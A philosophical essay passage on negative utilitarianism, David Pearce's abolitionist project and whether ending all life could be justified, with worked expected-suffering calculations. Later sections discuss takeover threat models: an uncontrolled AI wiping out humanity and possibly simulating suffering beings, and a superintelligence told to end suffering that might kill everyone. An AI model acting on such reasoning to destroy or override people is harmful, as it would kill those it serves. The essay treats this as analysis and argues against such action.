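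Wishes to live can still be outweighed, because future people will also have thwarted wishes. Suppose ending the world would thwart 100 units of preference for each of 8 billion living people, or 800 billion in total. If 100 billion people will live later and each will have 10 units thwarted, letting the world continue would thwart 1 trillion units. Ending the world would then be the lesser evil, even if nobody now alive would have another wish thwarted if it continued. The FAQ concedes this in theory, but adds that the result would reverse if future lives improved enough. The preference-based version therefore explains why ending life would seriously wrong the living, but doesn't rule it out.

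Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, also prefers this direction. He finds none of the versions based on pain and pleasure satisfactory as a theory of benevolence, but thinks two preference-based ones deserve further study. Pearce cannot adopt either of these while he holds that only experience below hedonic zero matters ethically.

Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) makes a more radical change. It recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life, and treats frustration of the second as equally bad in itself. Whether anyone has a duty depends first on whether those affected accept the frustration of their needs. If they do, nobody has a duty to act. If they don't but can prevent it themselves, doing so is prudent but not a duty. If they need help, others have a provisional duty to give it. Where helping some people would frustrate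 the needs of others, Häyry defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry instead of adding up the frustrations.

Under this procedure, no one has a duty to press what Häyry calls the Big Red Button, because humanity can accept that living on frustrates human needs. Anyone who dissents may decide only for themselves. A unanimous decision to let the species end would be rational, but still not a duty. He also extends some protection to animals, since they generally try to stay alive and may have a will to survive.

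Häyry's answer depends on treating humanity as a single agent that can consent for all its members. But people yet to be born have not consented to anything, and he relies on this when he discusses having children. He argues that parents impose frustration on someone who has no say, so they have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce. If he considered future people in the same way in the button case, their needs would conflict with those of the living, and he would have to leave the decision to the wider inquiry.

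Häyry acknowledges that deferral adds a side constraint (a limit on what one may do to get better results) and takes his theory outside standard utilitarianism. The protection against pressing the button therefore comes from autonomy and this constraint, not from minimising suffering.

### Whether classical utilitarianism fares better

Smart thought classical utilitarians could condemn the ruler by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. In his example, they can do so if the future would be happy on balance.

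The comparison changes when the button also creates new beings. The philosopher Dale Jamieson drew attention to this replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson uses it to build five parallel cases. He specifies painless killing only in the three without replacement.

| Case | What happens | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | life on Earth ends | negative utilitarians |
| Paradise with Suffering | a paradise that would contain some suffering ends | negative utilitarians |
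| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | life ends because its future would be bad on balance | classical and negative utilitarians |
| Suboptimal Earth | new beings with a greater total of well-being replace everyone | classical utilitarians |
| Suboptimal Paradise | happier beings replace everyone in a paradise without suffering | classical utilitarians |

If the people of a paradise would have 1,000 units of happiness and their replacements would have 1,001, a classical utilitarian must approve of killing everyone for the extra unit. Absolute negative utilitarians are indifferent if neither group suffers, so they can't call the killing wrong. Lexical negative utilitarianism does no better than classical utilitarianism here, because it ranks outcomes by happiness when suffering is equal, which makes the replacement a duty.

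In other cases, negative utilitarianism opposes killing everyone. Suppose the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a much larger replacement would have 1,000 and 500. Classical utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, which gives totals of 90 and 500, so it favours killing everyone and replacing them. A negative utilitarian with only these two options would leave the present population alone, because replacing it would create 490 more units of suffering.

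It is also uncertain whether the actual world passes the classical test. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Given such disagreement, the ratings cannot settle whether life is good on balance, but they do show that a classical utilitarian who counts animals cannot simply assume that it is. In the Omelas discussion, Pearce suggests that for this reason the classical utilitarian may also have to press the OFF button.

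Knutsson finds the implications of classical utilitarianism more objectionable, because killing to prevent harm generally seems more defensible than killing to create happiness. His examples include putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting an attacker. But death ends the animal's own suffering, and the attacker threatens others. Most people whom the button would kill want to live and threaten nobody, so the examples do little to support pressing it.

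He also denies that positive experiences exist. He reports that even at the high points of his life, he has mainly felt relief. If this is true of everyone, painlessly ending the world would destroy no positive happiness. Pearce can't use this defence, because he expects life to become blissful, far above hedonic zero.

### The utilitronium shockwave

Pearce makes a similar charge on a larger scale, arguing that classical utilitarianism ultimately requires a utilitronium shockwave, the conversion of all accessible matter into pure bliss. If the matter that supports a civilisation could produce a thousand times as much happiness in another form, keeping the civilisation would waste nearly all of that happiness. Classical utilitarians would therefore have to replace human beings, along with their friendships, projects and changing moods. Pearce says negative utilitarians can support complex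 life and civilisation because they have no duty to keep increasing pleasure once suffering has ended.

Pearce's critic in the online discussion replied that negative utilitarians support civilisation only as a compromise and would otherwise delete all life. The critic added that if practical compromise is allowed, classical utilitarians won't carry out the shockwave either. The reply is fair, because Pearce compares what negative utilitarians would do in practice with what classical utilitarians would do with unlimited power. With unlimited power, negative utilitarians would press the button today instead of waiting for science to abolish suffering. In practice, both groups have reasons to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive.

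The two views still differ over a populated world without suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian considers it as good as any other world, while a classical utilitarian must replace it if the same resources could produce more happiness. But the negative utilitarian has no moral reason to preserve that world for its own sake, and even a small risk that suffering might return would count in favour of ending it.

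The critic also asked whether negative utilitarians would seek to create and sustain a variety of joyful experiences. Pearce answered that a policy of monotonous pleasure would be against negative utilitarianism if losing that variety would sadden you, so on this answer variety matters only because some people would miss it.

Defenders of the cessation button also use the example of a world of permanent contentment, without suffering or intense pleasure. Negative utilitarians would keep this world, but classical utilitarians would have to give it up for a world of bliss that ends in hell, if the bliss were great enough. With 1,000,000 units of bliss and 900,000 of suffering, the total is 100,000, compared with roughly zero for contentment.

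### Rights and the limits of parity

Knutsson concludes that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, because there are arguments at least as persuasive against classical utilitarianism. His conclusion depends on including replacement cases. If Smart's two options are the only ones, ending a world that is good on balance is wrong under classical utilitarianism, but right under negative utilitarianism if the world would otherwise contain any future suffering. But a theory of right action has to cover replacement too, and classical utilitarians who dismiss it as fanciful would also have to dismiss Smart's button.

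Two theories can be on a par and both be false. If people have a right not to be killed, or others have a duty not to kill them, pressing the button wrongs everyone who wants to live, even if happier beings replace them. Knutsson's comparison mainly concerns theories that judge acts by their results, and it isn't a reply to someone who rejects all such theories because of these cases.

A person may reasonably take a negative view of the world's future without being a negative utilitarian. In *Pessimism about the Future*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp asks whether it would be bad overall if a natural event instantly and permanently ended all sentient life on Earth. He argues that the pessimist's answer, that it would be good overall, is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, though he does not claim that it is true. He bases his case on the example of an hour of severe torture.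 It seems to him as reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could counterbalance that hour as to believe that some amount could.

Crisp considers an objection that divides the hour of torture into 3,600 seconds scattered across an enormously long and happy life. Preferring death to such a life seems a mistake, even though the seconds add up to an hour. One of his replies is that the dread and humiliation of torture take time to develop, so scattered seconds may not contain what makes the hour so bad. This is a good reply, but it means that a simple utilitarian calculation is wrong to treat the badness of torture as just a sum of momentary pains.

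To test for status quo bias, Crisp asks whether we would allow a new world to come into being with billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. If we are reluctant, we may become more willing to let our own world end. He adds that letting it end could be reasonable even for someone who believes in duties and rights, since future happiness would come with terrible suffering for innocent people. But his main case is about declining to prevent a natural event, so someone who accepts his conclusion can still hold that pressing the button would violate the rights of everyone it killed.

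## Why Pearce recommends abolishing suffering and protecting life

Nobody has a button that ends all life painlessly, so a negative utilitarian has to choose between actions that may fail and may do harm. Pearce believes that, given these risks, protecting life and changing its biology will lead to the least suffering.

### The case against any attempt

In the 2005 BLTC Research essay, Pearce argued that an attempt to end life would fail. He thought wars, pandemics and asteroid impacts might kill vast numbers of people but not everyone, and that people would soon settle other parts of the solar system. Negative utilitarians, of whom he estimated there were a few thousand at most, could not persuade humanity to end itself either. People who love life also tend to have more children than people who think reproduction creates suffering.

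Planning the end of all life would cause suffering, since even contemplating it distresses people. Pearce concludes that if a policy is sure to fail and plotting it makes things worse, a negative utilitarian is "ethically obliged to act and argue against it". Pearce (2026) adds a political reason, calling advocacy of killing everyone "a dangerous distraction" from ending suffering because it turns potential supporters into enemies.

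Pearce no longer seems certain that every attempt to end life would fail. In *David Pearce on Longtermism*, he warns that if suffering continues, some victims in the next century may have the technology to destroy the rest of the world along with themselves. But his case doesn't depend on that certainty. Suppose, for illustration, that doing nothing leaves 1,000 units of future suffering, and that a failed attempt adds 50 units of injury, grief and fear.

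| Option | Calculation | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 for certain | 1,000 |
| Attempt to end life, 1% chance of success | 1% × 0 + 99% × 1,050 | 1,039.5 |
| Campaign to cut suffering to 100, 20% chance of success | 20% × 100 + 80% × 1,000 | 820 |
| Painless button, certain and costless | 0 for certain | 0 |

The campaign is better than doing nothing, which is better than the attempt. The button is better than all three, so Pearce's advice depends on facts about the world and not on what his theory counts as ideal. With these numbers, an attempt would be better than doing nothing if its chance of success were above about 4.8 per cent, and better than the campaign if that chance were above about 21.9 per cent.

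### Laws, allies and doubt

Pearce wants the law to treat human and animal life as sacred. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, he calls this sanctity a fiction but supports it because the alternative would probably have worse consequences. This reasoning reflects his indirect negative utilitarianism. A law that let people kill whenever they judged it would reduce suffering would make everyone afraid, and some of those judgements would be wrong.

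The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* mentions a further danger, the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an irreversible step alone, the person likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its benefits. If 100 people independently consider such a step and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly taking it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. A firm rule against acting alone prevents this better than careful calculation by each person.

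Cooperation also requires compromise, as Pearce openly acknowledges in the case of predators. He writes on the forum that he would not be sad if the cat family peacefully died out, but most people are aghast at the idea, so he proposes genetically altering cats to remove their violence. In 2026 he made the same argument about wild animals in general. He wrote that negative utilitarianism naively favours letting them die out, but that a negative utilitarian should campaign for reforming nature because the public might accept that. His support for protecting animal species therefore depends partly on public feeling.

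Doubt about the theory is another reason for restraint. Future science might change what people believe about the value of pleasure and pain, and after extinction nobody would be left to act on its findings. The FAQ adds that people who value happiness in itself would regard an empty future as an immense loss, so even a small chance that they are right should count. Pearce also recommends raising people's mood because it would "minimise suffering" while keeping humanity's options open.

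### The abolitionist project

Pearce's abolitionist project aims to end suffering in all sentient life without ending life. Pain and low mood warn animals of injury and danger, so removing them without a substitute would be dangerous. He would replace them with gradients of well-being, feelings that still rise and fall in response to events but never drop below hedonic zero. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, he puts today's range of feeling at roughly −10 to +10 and imagines a later civilisation with a range of +70 to +100. Touching a hot stove might then lower someone's mood from 90 to 70, giving them enough reason to pull their hand away.

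The BLTC Research essay describes three routes to this future. The first is control of the brain's reward pathway. Pearce expected neuroscientists to find the final common pathway of pleasure "within the next few years", which would allow drugs and later gene therapies to raise mood safely for life. Street drugs can't do this because the brain adapts to them, and the user often ends up feeling worse.

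The second route is parents' genetic choices. Pearce predicted that within a few decades prospective parents would routinely choose genes for their children, and that most would want them to be happy. Those children would want the same for their own, from a higher starting point, so average mood would rise with each generation without anyone needing to accept negative utilitarianism.

The third route is meat grown from cells, which he expected to become cheaper than meat from slaughtered animals and at least as tasty. Factory farming would then collapse, and people would find the moral case against it easier to accept once they no longer had to give up a favourite food. For wild animals, he now proposes editing genes, turning predators into plant-eaters and controlling fertility so that the former prey do not multiply and starve.

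The date for the first forecast had passed by 2026, and Pearce still describes the molecular signature of pure bliss as a discovery to come. There has been more progress on the second. He cites a *Nature* report from June 2026 on the first precise genome editing of human embryos, a technique still far from ready for the clinic. In 2025 he noted that American companies were offering to screen embryos for IQ, and asked when one would screen for pain thresholds and mood. On the third, he says that factory farming is still expanding. He now thinks the technical obstacles are far less daunting than they looked 30 years ago, and that the main problem is political.

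Pearce's favourite evidence that abolishing suffering is biologically possible is Jo Cameron, a woman with a rare pair of genetic variants who feels almost no pain or anxiety and lives a normal life. Her father apparently had the condition too. Her case shows that a person can function well with very little suffering, but not that a whole society could, or that the same variants would work as well in people with different genes. Pearce acknowledges that many genes affect mood, that each has several effects, and that these effects depend on development and environment.

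### Why people might agree to it

Most schemes for a perfect world require people to give up some of what they care about. Pearce thinks his can avoid this, because raising a person's baseline mood need not change their preferences. Suppose someone's feelings score −4 during a commute, 1 at work and 6 with friends. Adding 10 to each gives 6, 11 and 16. The order and gaps stay the same, so the person still prefers friends to work and work to commuting, but is never miserable. Believers and atheists, or rival football fans, could accept the change without settling their disagreements.

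He also thinks the World Health Organization is already in place to promote the change. Its constitution defines health as a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being, which he says only genetic engineering could come close to achieving. He would present the programme as health care and keep negative utilitarianism in the background.

However, a uniform rise in mood would not preserve all values. A widow may think she ought to feel anguish at her husband's death, not just a dip in mood from 90 to 70. When Pearce explained his ideas to the philosopher Richard David Precht on German television in August 2025, one viewer called them horrific and another feared a drugged, uniform population. Pearce concluded that Germany was not ready. Online comments are poor evidence of what parents would choose in a clinic, but Pearce has no better evidence on the other side. In a post, he wondered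 what percentage of parents would want a child like Cameron.

### Would happier people be less likely to end the world?

Longtermists believe that our actions matter most for their effects on the very long-run future. Most of them want to prevent human extinction because they expect the future to contain a great deal of happiness. Pearce calls himself a longtermist "in a sense", since a genetic change could prevent suffering for as long as life lasts. He argues that other longtermists also have a reason to support ending involuntary suffering. It would be one of the most effective ways to reduce extinction risk, he says, because it would turn everybody into "fanatical life-lovers" with no wish to destroy the world.

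Pearce is thinking especially of people who would end the world to stop suffering. In the same essay, he writes that anyone who glimpsed how bad suffering can be would do so, and that he knows serious people who would help bring about extinction. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his advice to protect life, but they make it plausible that abolishing suffering would remove one motive for destruction.

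But Pearce notes that these people have little power, and the powerful people who have wanted to bring the world down with them were mostly not depressed. He mentions Hitler's March 1945 order to destroy Germany's infrastructure as defeat approached, and the Cold War slogan "Better dead than red". He thinks such impulses are also linked to suffering, because the prospect of failure triggers them. Perhaps nobody would prefer destruction to defeat if defeat no longer hurt.

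This is in tension with his claim that raising mood preserves people's values. Suppose a ruler rates victory at 6, the country's destruction at −3 and surrender at −5. Adding 10 to each gives 16, 7 and 5, so the ruler still prefers destruction to surrender. To make rulers less dangerous, the change must alter some of their preferences, and they might not consent to that. Perhaps the ruler ranks surrender last only because the humiliation would be unbearable, in which case making it milder would change the order. Pearce offers no evidence on this, and higher mood would not stop an asteroid. He calls the fortunate agreement between his aims and those of longtermists "highly suspect" and says he does not trust his own judgement about it.

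Even if the argument works, it gives classical utilitarians more reason to support the programme than it gives absolute negative utilitarians, who are indifferent to the survival of a world without suffering.

### S-risks and the FAQ's four reasons

If life continues, the future could also contain far more suffering than the past. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as risks of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. The group's 2017 talk *S-risks* classifies them as a subclass of existential risks, which are usually understood to include extinction. But a negative utilitarian has reason to treat extinction differently from s-risks, because extinction would prevent every later s-risk on Earth.

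The FAQ nevertheless gives four reasons why negative utilitarians should not raise the risk of extinction:

1. Trying to destroy the world is close to the worst thing they could do in the eyes of almost everyone else. It would provoke hostility and end any hope of cooperation.
2. War, arms races or the collapse of civilisation might only delay the settlement of space, and the people who eventually settled it might have crueller values or care less about safety.
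3. An AI outside human control might wipe out humanity and still create suffering. It could simulate evolution to learn from it, use programs that suffer as parts of its machinery, or build conscious robots, and it would probably spread through space.
4. Extinction is irreversible, and people may be wrong about both the facts and their own values.

These reasons depend on the FAQ's claim that an empty future and a decent one differ much less in suffering than a decent future and a terrible one. Suppose the empty, decent and terrible futures contain 0, 10 and 1,000 units of suffering. If the future would otherwise be decent, a reckless act with a 50 per cent chance of preventing it and a 1 per cent chance of making it terrible leads to 14.9 expected units, compared with 10 for leaving things alone. But if the future already has a 5 per cent chance of being terrible, its expected suffering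 is 59.5 units, and extinction would avoid all of it. The gap therefore shows that terrible futures matter most, but it doesn't show that extinction would be worse than taking the chance. That conclusion depends on the FAQ's further claim that working with others is a better way to prevent terrible futures than trying to stop the future altogether.

The FAQ also distinguishes refusing to raise extinction risk from trying to lower it. Shelters that helped a few people survive a catastrophe might be bad on this view, because the civilisation the survivors rebuilt could be less humane. The FAQ recommends warning the people who build shelters but not fighting them, and perhaps agreeing with them that both sides will work on something else.

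Pearce has said little about s-risks, partly because he fears that describing ways to cause extreme suffering might give someone the idea. When a commenter asked in 2025 whether groups that study s-risks should close, he answered no, "but think before you publish". He believes the best way to prevent s-risks is to phase out suffering, although he calls this reasoning "awfully convenient". One reason to doubt it is that the knowledge needed to remove suffering could also be used to intensify it. In 2026 he wrote that a few AI risks were too nasty to put in print but that most were "moonshine".

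Pearce used to be an unpaid adviser to the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to an older version of its *Team* page. A biography on the EA Forum still gives him that role, but he is not among the six advisers listed on the center's current *Team* page.

### Whether computers could suffer

The FAQ's third reason assumes that computers might be conscious. Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, notes that many people take this for granted, but Pearce does not. His doubt comes from the binding problem, the question of how billions of separate brain cells produce a unified experience. He asks us to imagine that every 1 and 0 in a computer is a tiny speck of experience. Running a program would rearrange the specks, but he sees no reason for them to join into a mind that could suffer, however intelligent the program was.

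Pearce thinks brains bind experiences through quantum superposition, a physical state that combines several possibilities in one, and that ordinary digital computers cannot do the same. Critics object that superpositions in a warm, wet brain would break down far too quickly to matter. Pearce admits the idea sounds crazy but says experiments could test it. Even if he is right that nobody has explained how computers could bind experiences, that doesn't show they can't, since nobody has confirmed an explanation of how brains do it either.

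His view removes much of the FAQ's third reason, with an awkward result. In 2025 he discussed a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Pearce wrote that advanced AI was "win-win" from a negative utilitarian perspective, because it would either help to abolish suffering or end it by killing us. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might simulate the origins of other AIs, including conscious beings who suffer. Pearce answered that simulations cannot suffer, so suffering would end permanently if AI wiped out humanity. He hoped Yudkowsky was right that the end was near, but predicted that suffering would last for centuries.

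Pearce also argued that if computers could suffer after all, a superintelligent one would understand everyone's pain and act kindly. Yudkowsky objected that knowing how strongly pain motivates someone else does not make it motivate you. Pearce's own account of factory farming supports the objection, since people know that pigs suffer and still pay for them to be killed.

Pearce denies that classical digital computers can suffer, but he warns that people who deny digital suffering must make sure they are not making a catastrophic mistake. Suppose he gives a 1 per cent chance that computers can be conscious, and that if they can, an uncontrolled AI would create 1,000,000 units of suffering. The expected suffering would be 10,000 units, ten times the amount left by doing nothing in the earlier example. He leaves open what quantum computers might do and thinks an unconscious AI could design extreme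 suffering without understanding what it was making.

AI also challenges his practical case for protecting life. Pearce expects that a superintelligent machine built to follow negative utilitarianism would wipe everyone out, and he suggests adding a rule against killing. In 2026 he asked whether an AI told to end suffering might end life instead of reprogramming it. The argument that an attempt to end life would fail gives a few thousand people with little power a reason not to try, but it wouldn't apply to a machine that could succeed.

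### Suffering beyond Earth

If computers cannot suffer, biological life is the main remaining source of suffering, and some of that life may be on other planets. Pearce leans towards thinking that life is extremely rare, but he hopes that if other worlds have animals that starve and eat one another, our descendants will send rescue missions. He doubts that biological humans could make the journey, so AI would have to do the work.

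This possibility gives a negative utilitarian a reason to keep civilisation going. Suppose that life on Earth would otherwise cause 1,000 more units of suffering, but that its descendants have a 30 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 units elsewhere. Survival would then prevent an expected 1,500 units, more than the 1,000 it would cause, and so would be better than even a painless extinction. With a 10 per cent chance, it would prevent only 500 expected units, and extinction would be better. Space travel could also spread suffering, so Pearce insists on abolishing it on Earth before settling other planets.

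Rescue missions are hard to reconcile with another of Pearce's hopes, that our descendants will eventually be unable even to conceive of suffering. People who could not conceive of it would have no reason to look for it on other worlds. Pearce recognises that "premature ignorance is dangerous", so they would have to stay informed, or leave the search to machines, for as long as anyone might be left to rescue. Some suffering may also be out of reach. In the 2005 essay, Pearce considers theories in which new universes form endlessly, many of them perhaps full of agony, and nothing people do on Earth could help anyone there.
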